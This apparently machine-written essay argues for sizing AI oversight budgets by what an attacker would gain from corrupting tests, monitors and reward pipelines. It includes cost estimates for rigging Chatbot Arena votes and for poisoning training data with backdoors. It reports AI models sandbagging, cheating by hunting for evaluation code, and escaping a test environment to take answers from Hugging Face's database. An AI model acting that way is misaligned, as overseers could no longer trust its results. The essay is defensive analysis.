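# Sizing AI oversight budgets by what an adversary would gain from subverting them

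## What an oversight budget buys and who might attack it

AI oversight is the work of checking what an AI system can do and how it behaves. The companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of this checking through tests, monitors and training rewards. They use the results to decide whether to change how they train a model, whether to release it, and whether to shut down a running copy. The people, software and data that produce one such result make up an oversight pipeline.

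A developer has to decide how much to spend on an oversight pipeline. Debate about human oversight has mostly been about whether it works. In *Secure human oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), several of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, examine whether someone could attack it, a question they found neglected. A wrong result is often worth money or power to someone, who may go to some trouble to get it. This suggests sizing the budget by estimating what an attacker would gain from corrupting the pipeline, and spending until the attack would cost more than that.

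### What the three kinds of pipeline decide

Before releasing a model, a developer evaluates it by setting it tasks and scoring the results. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of a security failure during such tests, OpenAI writes that it runs cybersecurity evaluations to learn what its models can do and to determine what safeguards they need in deployment. Evaluations can also supply evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) expect that regulators might come to use such arguments. They also point out that all these uses assume that a model's behaviour during a test is a guide to its behaviour afterwards.

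A corrupted evaluation can make a model look more capable than it is, for example when the model has already seen the answers. A model can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, so that it looks less dangerous than it is. The developer may then release it with safeguards too weak for its actual abilities.

Monitoring covers a model while it works and during parts of its training. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's system in order: probes that read the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people. The system produces alerts, which determine whether the work continues. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI's automated alerts have paged researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects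 them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An attacker usually wants a monitor's alert either not to fire or to be dismissed as a mistake. Gaps in coverage also prevent alerts, with no effort from the attacker. OpenAI's monitors of its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations that went wrong in July 2026. The company later worked out that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached another firm's servers. Two outside testers then spent three weeks inside OpenAI, estimating how much of its agents' activity the monitors covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported a number of new vulnerabilities.

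In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software uses that score, called the reward, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, another model or a paid person. A corrupted reward changes the model itself, whereas a false test score only misleads people about it.

Kovařík and colleagues recount two accidents that give an idea of the damage. In one, researchers used human judgments to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, but training produced one that only appeared to grasp it. In the other, a typing error flipped a sign in the reward for GPT-2, an early language model, so training pushed the model towards inappropriate content instead of away from it. Someone with access to the grading code could flip a sign on purpose with a very small change.

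Problems in one pipeline can also cause problems in another. During a training run that contributed to the main model behind the July incident, OpenAI found rising rates of elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files or for the evaluation code, which the rewards reinforced. The company thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar techniques later in its cybersecurity evaluations.

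### Who would want a false result

Six kinds of adversary come up in the literature or follow easily from it.

- A contestant on a public ranking wants a higher place than its product has earned. Some smartphones, as Kovařík and colleagues note, run software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks. An AI company that trained its model on leaked questions from a leaderboard would be doing much the same.
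- A developer may game its own safety test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a cleaner mode.
- A criminal may attack oversight for money. Ditz and colleagues have in mind cybercriminals who target high-risk AI systems for ransom; an extortionist might, for instance, blind the staff who watch over a hospital's AI system before demanding payment.
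- A state may want a rival's models to work for it. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes backdoors: an attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger phrase makes the model write insecure code.
- An employee or contractor may take a bribe. A person whom a developer pays to grade a model's answers could sell the grades.
- The model itself may corrupt the result. In July 2026, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed, models under test broke out of their isolated environment and took the test's solutions from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

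These categories overlap, since a state or a criminal can work through a bribed contractor. Many people are in a position to take such a bribe. The start-up Mercor, for example, hires contractors to give training feedback, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Katherine Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that contractors were suing Mercor over a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers. The report mentions no tampering with feedback, but such records would help anyone looking for a grader to bribe or blackmail.

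An attacker also does not need to be large. IAPS reports that in 2025 a single security researcher, Pliny the Liberator, backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the developer used for training.

Among the possible attackers, a developer that games its own test is an awkward case because it also controls the oversight budget. A company that profits from a false pass has no reason to fund the checks that would prevent it, so a regulator, customer or outside evaluator has to set the standard or do the checking. A few such arrangements exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out terms for four outside organisations, including rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Transluce is one of the four, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site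 review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

### The deterrence rule

The rule needs two quantities. The cost of corruption, C, is the least an attacker must spend or risk to make a pipeline give the result the attacker wants. Risk counts as well as cash, so a likely prison sentence or the loss of a career belongs in C. The profit from corruption, P, is what the attacker gains from the false result before subtracting the cost of obtaining it. Under the deterrence rule, a developer funds oversight until

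C > P.

An attacker who is in it for the gain, and who knows both figures, then has no reason to try.

The figures in this example are invented. A criminal uses an AI model to run a fraud, and another month of undisturbed access would bring in $200,000. The monitor flags the account. A single reviewer on the night shift handles the alert and would close it for a $30,000 bribe. With C at $30,000 and P at $200,000, the criminal would net $170,000 by paying the reviewer.

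The developer responds by assigning every severe alert to two reviewers, drawn at random from a team of eight, who must both agree to close it. The criminal has to pay bribes before knowing who will get the alert, so guaranteeing the result now means bribing all eight for $240,000, which is more than the fraud would bring in. Bribing only some of the team would also lose money. Six reviewers cost $180,000 and give roughly a 54 per cent chance that both reviewers drawn have been bribed, which is worth about $107,000 to the criminal. The developer has therefore met the rule, at least for bribery.

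### Three sums that are easy to confuse

Suppose the second reviewer costs the developer $80,000 a year, and a successful fraud would cost it $3 million in claims and repairs (both figures are again invented). The example now has three amounts: the $80,000 the developer spends, the $210,000 this adds to the attacker's cost, and the $3 million the developer loses if the attack succeeds. People easily confuse them, which leads to expensive mistakes.

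Oversight spending does not raise attacker cost at a fixed rate. Suppose a stolen administrator login, which can close alerts without any reviewer, sells for $60,000. An attacker takes the cheapest path, so C is $60,000, whatever the reviewers would charge. The developer's $80,000 has added only $30,000 to the attacker's cost, and the fraud still pays. If the developer then spends $5,000 on hardware keys for administrators, so that a stolen login no longer works, C goes back up to $240,000. The keys add $180,000 to the attacker's cost, but only because the $80,000 purchase was already in place. A budget total alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a pipeline is to corrupt.

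Besides salaries and software, the defender's oversight budget should include the cost of delaying its own work, which may well be the largest item. After the July incident, and with evidence that a coming model was unusually capable, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

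The inequality C > P compares two figures from the attacker's side and leaves out the defender's loss. The developer in the example meets it at $240,000 whether a successful fraud would cost the developer $3 million or $3,000. The extra reviewer is plainly a waste if the loss would be $3,000, but if it would be $3 million, the developer might want much more protection than the rule requires. Rival rules that start from the loss would provide more.

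The July incident shows that an attacker's gain can be much smaller than the loss it causes. According to OpenAI, most of the agents involved already had the correct answers, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found them. This did not improve their scores, but two companies had to investigate and repair their systems. The incident also shows why P should be read as the gain an attacker expects, since that expectation can motivate an attack even when there is nothing to gain.

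### Where the idea comes from, and whether anyone uses it

The inequality is most familiar in blockchain security, where designers ask whether bribing the people who validate transactions would cost more than it earns. Other fields offer ways to estimate its terms. The bounties that software companies pay for reported flaws give some indication of what a flaw costs to find. Economists have studied how often to audit and how severely to punish cheats who weigh the risk of being caught, and security specialists study what it takes to get an insider to betray their organization. Little of this work has been applied to AI testing. Kovařík and colleagues note that economics already has a large literature on monitoring, testing and controlling agents, and they list applying it properly to AI as future work.

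No AI laboratory, evaluator or regulator appears to publish an oversight budget set by the deterrence rule. The rule is a proposal drawn from other fields.

Laboratories have published other reasons for strengthening oversight. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a model called Astra might cross a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI also announced "significantly more compute resources" for monitoring its models' reasoning, but did not say how large the increase was or how much an attacker would have to spend to get past the monitoring. An estimate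 of P could accompany any of these reasons, and a safety case would be a natural place to include it.

The closest equivalent to the rule in work on AI comes from a different setting, markets in which AI agents hire and pay one another. *SoK*, a survey of these markets by Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), examines deals where the buyer's money sits in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. An evaluator who can release money by approving bad work is worth corrupting, and the survey's economic analysis covers the incentives to do so. The survey also checks whether systems limit the acceptance of bad work. A system can state this limit as an error rate or as a minimum cost of attack, which is close to C. Of the 12 systems and standards assessed, seven offered such a limit only in a restricted form and five did not establish one.

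## Choosing a rule and estimating the attacker's gain

The deterrence rule has two alternatives. Under the loss-minimising rule, a developer ignores the attacker's gain and keeps spending on oversight until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of its own expected loss. Under the capacity rule, it chooses an attacker with a stated budget and skill level and builds a pipeline to withstand that attacker, however much the attacker would gain. The three rules can produce very different budgets for the same pipeline.

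### Deterring a thief

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, modelled outsiders who discover an unreported flaw in a widely used product and exploit it against one victim after another. A company is not safe, they argue, merely because finding the flaw would cost a thief more than the thief could take from that one company. The thief can spread the cost over everyone who uses the product. They put the value of a flaw to such a thief at

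(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × fine) ÷ chance of exposure.

The part in brackets is the average profit from one theft. Exposure means that a theft reveals the flaw to the defenders, who then fix it. If each theft carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the thief can expect about 20 thefts before the flaw is fixed.

Suppose a theft has an 80 per cent chance of yielding $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to a $1 million fine. Each theft is then worth $70,000 on average, so the flaw is worth $1.4 million. If the defenders double the chance of exposure from 5 to 10 per cent, the flaw's value halves to $700,000, even though each theft is as likely to succeed as before.

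The same reasoning applies to a monitor. Suppose a fraudster finds a way to phrase requests so that the monitor misses the fraud. This phrasing works on every account the monitor covers until someone notices. A developer that regularly rechecks old conversations for missed fraud therefore reduces the profit from corruption, P, without making the monitor harder to fool.

The deterrence rule requires no guess about how often attacks will come, and an attack that nobody attempts needs no investigation or repair. But it only works on people who weigh their expected gains against their expected losses. Schechter and Smith limit their model to thieves who will not attack at an expected loss. They treat terrorists separately, because terrorists benefit from damage even if they steal nothing.

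### Minimising the defender's loss

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, start from the defender's side. Let L be the loss from a breach, multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all, and let v be the chance that an attack succeeds against the defences already in place. The expected loss is then vL. Extra spending of z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z), and the net benefit is

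[v − S(z)]L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar of spending reduces the expected loss, but by less than the dollar before it. The net benefit is therefore greatest where the next dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, that is, where −S′(z)L = 1.

For the two families of curves they examined, the best level of spending never exceeded 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. There is a short way to see why. Write S(z) as v × e^(−h), where h starts at zero and grows as spending cuts the risk. Suppose that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Then h never speeds up, so h is at least z × h′. At the optimum, h′ × S(z) × L = 1. Putting these together gives

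z ≤ h/h′ = h × S(z) × L = h × e^(−h) × vL.

The maximum of h × e^(−h) is 1/e, at h = 1, so z cannot exceed vL/e. An expected loss vL of $20 million would never justify spending more than about $7.4 million.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable asset is not always worth protecting. In one of their numerical examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the chance of a successful attack is between roughly 10 and 70 per cent. Above that range, protection costs more than it saves. A test whose answers are already widely available online is probably too exposed to be worth protecting, and the developer would do better to write a new one.

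Two mathematicians, Baryshnikov and Lelarge, independently proved that the 37 per cent bound holds for all curves with the property used above, that each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the last. Without that property, the bound can fail. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) considers defences that eliminate a risk completely once the defender has spent a fixed sum. The best spending can then approach 50 per cent of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions, and nearly 100 per cent if one technical assumption is relaxed. Some defences for oversight pipelines work this way, such as the hardware keys in the earlier example, which made stolen logins useless, so I would not treat 37 per cent as a ceiling for these pipelines.

 

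Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and national assets from their model, because a firm facing ruin would sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, and they treat spending as a single decision. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets defences lose value over time and each attack temporarily make another more likely. With one set of illustrative parameters, this clustering raises the attack rate from a baseline of 27 per period to a long-run average of 67.5. In simulations, spending that responds to attacks as they arrive did significantly better than a fixed plan. This gives an oversight team a reason to hold back some money for the weeks after an incident.

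A major advantage of the loss-minimising rule is that a developer can use it to decide when to stop spending more on oversight. It also covers accidents and malicious attackers, where there is no profit to estimate.

### Withstanding a chosen attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, covers the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five classes. The budget for each class is an upper limit for a single operation.

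| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
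| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders belong to class 3 despite having far less money, because their access makes up for it and stopping them takes a similar investment.

Each class has a matching security level. A system at Security Level 3, for example, can probably stop a class 3 attacker. RAND is more cautious about Level 5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most class 5 operations. The levels are cumulative. Level 1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and access logs. Level 2 adds outside security reviews, and Level 3 adds an insider-threat programme and two independent layers of defence. At Level 4, hardware limits how quickly data can leave the system.

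RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reprinted the classes and their budgets unchanged and extended the framework to the research ideas behind AI models. But Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 work, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. A pipeline that could withstand a $10,000 attacker in 2024 may not withstand an attacker with the same budget today.

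A developer can use the capacity rule without knowing what a false result is worth, which helps when the attacker's gain would be political or military. It can also hire testers, give them a stated budget and see whether they get in. But the rule doesn't determine which class to choose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave organisations to decide what deserves protection, and the higher levels are expensive because they may involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel.

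The attacker classes transfer to oversight more easily than the security measures do. A limit on outgoing data makes weights hard to steal because they take up terabytes, but it wouldn't prevent someone from falsifying a test score, which may require changing a single number. The 2026 work on research ideas is a closer match to oversight, since a thief can steal an idea after a brief conversation.

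### One case under all three rules

In an invented example, a false result would cost a developer $40 million and an attack currently has a 50% chance of success, so the expected loss is $20 million. Spending z on oversight divides the chance of success by 1 + z/$1 million. The attacker would gain $50 million from a successful attack.

Under the loss-minimising rule, the developer chooses the spending, z, that gives the lowest total of spending and remaining expected loss. In millions of dollars, this total is z + 20/(1 + z), which is lowest when (1 + z)² = 20. The developer therefore spends about $3.5 million, which cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50 to 11 per cent and leaves an expected loss of about $4.5 million.

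Under the deterrence rule, an attack must cost the attacker at least $50 million. How much the developer must spend to achieve that depends on how much each dollar of defence adds to the cost of an attack. If a dollar adds $20, the developer must spend $2.5 million; if it adds 50 cents, the developer must spend $100 million. Willemson noted in 2006 that nobody had worked out how to convert between defence spending and attack cost.

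The capacity rule gives neither answer. RAND's attacker budgets jump from $10 million at Level 4 to $1 billion at the next level, so a developer that chose Level 4 would prepare for an attacker with a fifth of the money this one could profitably spend.

The answers differ partly because Gordon and Loeb's attacker never reacts, so the chance of an attack is the same whether the prize is $50 or $50 million. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) instead models an attacker who chooses how many attempts to make. If each attempt costs c and success brings a gain of G, the attacker gives up only when the chance of success per attempt falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when G is much larger than c.

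Suppose each attempt in the example costs $1 million. The attacker then gives up once an attempt's chance of success falls to about 2 per cent, but the developer's $3.5 million has only reduced it to 11 per cent. The attacker's best plan is to make about 15 attempts, which together have an 83 per cent chance of success. This makes the developer's expected loss $33 million rather than $4.5 million. The modest budget also leads to more attacks, since the attacker would have made only about five attempts against the original defences.

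On this curve, reducing the chance to 2 per cent costs about $24 million. An attacker would then have to spend about $50 million, on average, for each success, which is what the deterrence rule requires. The developer does better spending $24 million than keeping the smaller budget, which would cost it $37 million in spending and expected losses. However, $24 million is more than three times what the 37 per cent bound would allow.

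The two rules can therefore agree once the attacker reacts. Ebel and Mitra found that a defender's best choice is always to spend enough to deter the attacker completely, some lesser amount, or nothing. Full deterrence is best when the defender's loss is large relative to the attacker's gain, after adjusting for each side's costs of effort. When the gain is much larger than the loss, the defender may do best to spend nothing. For example, the operator of a public ranking might lose $100,000 from a false result worth $5 million to a contestant, and would have little reason of its own to pay for deterrence.

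The opposite case, in which the attacker gains little but the damage is vast, is more worrying for AI. Suppose someone could earn $200,000 from a false result that would cost the developer $1 billion. Deterrence is cheap because an attack need only cost slightly more than $200,000. But suppose there is still a 2 per cent chance each year that someone corrupts the pipeline out of spite, for a political cause, or because they overestimate the gain. The expected loss is again $20 million, and on the same curve the developer should spend another $3.5 million. If the loss would ruin the developer, it should spend more, and choosing a RAND class to withstand may be a more sensible way to set the budget.

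Much of the damage might also fall on people outside the company, whose losses do not appear in its accounts. Gordon and colleagues added such losses to the model in 2015. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), they found that the level of spending that is best for society rises by at most 37 per cent of the expected loss to outsiders. A developer has little incentive to spend the extra money unless a regulator or court requires it.

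### Estimating what an attacker would gain

Revenue is the easiest place to start for a commercial attacker. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. In late 2025, OpenAI expected to end the year at around $20 billion and Anthropic had reached almost $7 billion, according to Lee in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*. The total nearly quadrupled in less than a year, so an estimate of P based on revenue goes out of date within months.

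The ranges below use invented assumptions, except for the state, where they rest on RAND's budgets.

| Attacker | Assumptions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking contestant with $1 billion in annual revenue | First place raises sales by 0.5–5% for three months; half of the extra revenue is profit | $0.6 million–$6 million |
| Ranking contestant with $50 billion in annual revenue | The same | $31 million–$310 million |
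| Developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, avoiding a delay | A failed test delays release by 4–12 weeks; 5–20% of revenue depends on the new model; half of that is profit | $100 million–$1.2 billion |
| Criminal with a reusable way past a monitor | Each use brings in $20,000–$200,000; 50–80% of attempts succeed; each carries a 2–20% chance of exposure | $50,000–$8 million |
| State | Budgets for standard and top-priority operations | $10 million to more than $1 billion |

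For a company competing in a ranking, the gain is the profit on the extra sales that a higher place brings. The weakest input is the share of sales that depends on rank, which a company could estimate by comparing its own sales before and after it moved up or down. A start-up about to raise money may care more about its valuation, so the estimate of its gain should start with that.

A developer that games its own safety test can release its new model sooner. Its gain includes only the revenue that depends on the new model, since customers would keep paying for the old one during a delay. Some customers would buy the new model later anyway, which lowers the gain, as does any fine the developer expects to pay. If senior management orders the tampering, the attacker's gain is the company's whole gain. An employee acting alone may be after a $50,000 bonus, and much weaker controls could be enough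 to deter that.

Criminals buy and sell, so market prices can help estimate an attacker's gain. RAND gives the example of an estimate that buying or developing an exploit for running code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000. Anyone who pays that much for profit presumably expects to earn more from it. Victims' losses are a poor substitute for market prices. Callegaro and colleagues cite IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost nearly $5 million in 2024, but the attacker doesn't receive the money a victim spends on repairs.

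A state might want a monitor to miss the theft of a model. One way to check the value of that theft is to estimate the replacement cost, which is what the state would pay to train an equivalent model itself. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Replacement cost falls quickly as a model ages. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued and the price of computing stayed the same, matching GPT-4 after 40 months would cost about $2.4 million. Stealing a new model would also save the state the time needed to catch up, which may be worth more than the training cost.

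A backdoor in a rival's model has no obvious substitute whose price would indicate its value, so the amount states are prepared to spend is used as a rough guide. A state that commits $1 billion to an operation presumably expects at least that much value from it. But the operation may cost much less than that, because the state can reuse tools and access it already has.

These ranges are wide, and giving only a midpoint would hide the uncertainty. Deterrence fails whenever the true gain exceeds the cost of corruption, so a developer should normally budget for the upper end of the range, unless that would cost more than the losses it prevents. Better evidence can also narrow the range. For the criminal, the chance of exposure alone accounts for a tenfold difference in the estimated gain, and the developer could measure that chance by planting fake frauds and counting how many its staff later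 find.

### When one pipeline guards many decisions

An estimate of the attacker's gain from a single decision can be far too low if the attacker can reuse the same flaw. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer puts 12 releases a year through the same test suite, and a false pass on each is worth $5 million to the same attacker. Each use of a flaw in the suite carries a 10 per cent chance of exposure. By Schechter and Smith's reasoning, the attacker can expect to use the flaw about 7.2 times over the year, which makes it worth about $36 million. A developer that looked at one release at a time would aim to make an attack cost just over $5 million, and the attacker would still make a large profit.

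Schechter and Smith also consider thieves who automate an attack and hit many targets at once, before anyone can fix the flaw. If each extra target adds one percentage point to the risk of losing everything, the thief does best by attacking about 50 targets, with an even chance of success and an expected haul worth 25 single thefts. When all the targets share the same defence, each extra target may add hardly any risk, and the thief can attack many more. A criminal who knows how to get past a monitor could do this with thousands of accounts.

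Schechter and Smith thought insiders were a simpler case because a typical insider commits one crime against one organisation. The defender can then compare the loot directly with the cost of the attack. This does not hold for an insider who can edit shared grading code. One change could affect every training run that uses the code, and the insider might sell that change to several buyers. The developer should then add up what all the buyers would pay.

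## Measuring what it costs to corrupt tests and training data

The deterrence rule also requires a figure for the cost of corruption, C. Attackers rarely disclose what they spend, but researchers have estimated the cost of a few attacks by simulating them or carrying them out in a laboratory. The attackers in these studies are outsiders with no authorised access, who work through things anyone can reach, such as a voting page or a website that later becomes training data.

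### The price of first place in a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's developers to estimate what rigging the ranking would cost. Their formula is

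⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + set-up cost.

The attacker needs N actions, each a prompt or a vote. The site allows m actions per account, so the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. The set-up cost is a one-time payment for software that recognises the target model's anonymous answers.

If the site had no defences, an attacker would need only one account and actions would cost almost nothing, so nearly all the cost would be set-up. Huang and colleagues put that at $440 at most, the price of collecting sample answers to 200 prompts at $2.20 per prompt. The real site has always had some defences, including bot detection, so $440 was never the price of attacking it. The figure is useful mainly as a baseline for working out how much each defence adds to the cost.

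To estimate N, the researchers simulated an attacker on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes. They assumed the attacker could recognise the target model 95 per cent of the time. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the attacker needed 45,000 interactions to cast them, because the site picks models at random and the target seldom comes up.

If the site refuses to count any prompt that someone has used before, the attacker has to prepare separately for every prompt, which Huang and colleagues estimate costs about $2.20 per action. The 45,000 interactions then cost about $99,000, 225 times the price with no defense. The last column of this table applies the same $2.20 to other moves in the simulation.

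| Move in the ranking | Votes | Interactions | Cost at $2.20 per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | $99,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 | $242,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | $453,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | $53,000 |

The $99,000 figure assumes that the site treats a prompt as used even when no vote follows. If the site checked only the prompts that came with votes, the attacker would pay for 696 of them, or about $1,500. The $2.20 figure also reflects what AI companies charged for their models' answers at the time, so the defence weakens whenever those prices fall. The attacker with the most to gain is a developer promoting its own model, and the defence may not work at all against that developer because it has easier ways to recognise its own model's answers.

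Limiting the number of actions per account raises a different term in the formula, the cost of accounts. Suppose each account costs $5 because the site requires a phone number, and each allows ten actions (both figures are invented). The attacker then needs 4,500 accounts, which adds $22,500 to the cost of the attack. Most honest voters would probably not notice the limit, since the roughly 477,000 people in the simulation cast an average of 3.5 votes each.

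The site can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this caught careless attackers but missed those who were more careful. Publishing slightly altered scores helped expose the careful attackers too, but larger alterations made the public ranking less accurate.

### Newer estimates for the same site

A published cost applies to one method of attack, and someone may find a cheaper one. Min, Pang and colleagues soon did, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). They noted that the earlier approach could need more than 10,000 interactions to raise a model by one place, while their own method improved rankings with only hundreds. At $2.20 each, 1,000 interactions would cost $2,200. The models they promoted were not competing for first place, so this figure doesn't directly replace the $99,000, but it suggests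 that the $99,000 is best read as an upper limit.

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues updated the evidence using about 100,000 public votes from the same site, now known as LMArena. They studied three kinds of manipulation: dishonest voting, choosing prompts that suit one model, and submitting extra models that distort the others' scores. Each could raise some models by 15 places or more. Dishonest votes amounting to less than 2 per cent of the total could raise a model by two or three places.

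Fleisig and colleagues also tested whether a ranking with more votes is safer, using sets of votes from a quarter to twice the size of the original. The effort needed grew roughly in line with the number of votes. LMArena's main text ranking now holds more than 5 million votes, about three times as many as in the 2025 simulation. If the trend continues that far, moving a model from second to first would take about 135,000 interactions and cost roughly $300,000 at $2.20 each. This projection is rough because it goes well beyond the sizes they tested and doesn't account for how close the top two models are today.

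On the same assumptions, each honest vote adds about six cents to the attacker's cost, so smaller rankings are much less protected. LMArena's coding and search rankings have around 100,000 votes each, so 2 per cent is 2,000 votes, which would cost $4,400.

These amounts are low compared with the possible gains. Under the invented assumptions in the previous section, first place was worth between $0.6 million and $6 million to a company with $1 billion in annual revenue. Even a $300,000 attack would be worthwhile for that company unless it feared getting caught. Nobody appears to have shown that such an attack has happened. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts. Neither Huang's team nor Fleisig's tried to move the live rankings.

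### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data publishes documents and hopes a developer will collect them. The aim is usually to plant a backdoor that a trigger phrase activates. Ordinary tests don't contain the phrase, so a model with a backdoor may pass them.

Earlier studies generally assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

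One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

An attack therefore need not cost more as the model becomes more valuable. Suppose each document costs $2 to write and place (an invented price). The attacker pays $500 for 250 documents whether the model will earn $10 million or $10 billion. This is worse for the defender than with rankings, where honest votes at least dilute the dishonest ones. If a developer relied on the size of its training data for protection, the attacker's gain would rise with each new model while C stayed the same.

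The figure of 250 is much less general than the pattern. The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which might satisfy a saboteur but would be of little use to a thief. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor would survive the further training that developers give a model before release. In a related experiment, where the backdoor switched the model's language from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened it. The largest model tested was also small compared with today's commercial systems.

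Other behaviours seem to need more documents. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, added poisoned examples to a 4-billion-parameter model at a later stage of training. Across 161 runs, the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted behaviour could survive later training on clean data. In a single run with 2,500 documents, though, the behaviour appeared on only 1.4 per cent of test prompts.

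Dollar prices for corrupting training data are scarce. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an older estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a large image dataset. That is some 40,000 images at a fraction of a cent each. The estimate is a weak guide to the cost of poisoning a current language model, whose developer may filter its data more carefully. But a single researcher put a backdoor into DeepSeek R1, as mentioned earlier, which also suggests that an individual can sometimes afford such an attack.

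Filtering multiplies the attacker's cost. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and a filter removes 90 per cent of them, the attacker must publish 2,500. If the filter removes 99 per cent, the attacker must publish 25,000, which raises the cost from $500 to $50,000 at the invented price of $2 each. That filter would also catch 24,750 suspicious documents, a strong hint of an attempted attack. Souly and colleagues point out that the developer also has the advantage of acting second, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

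### The cheapest path

As with the stolen login in the earlier example, the cheapest path sets C. If the available methods cost C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ, then

C = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ).

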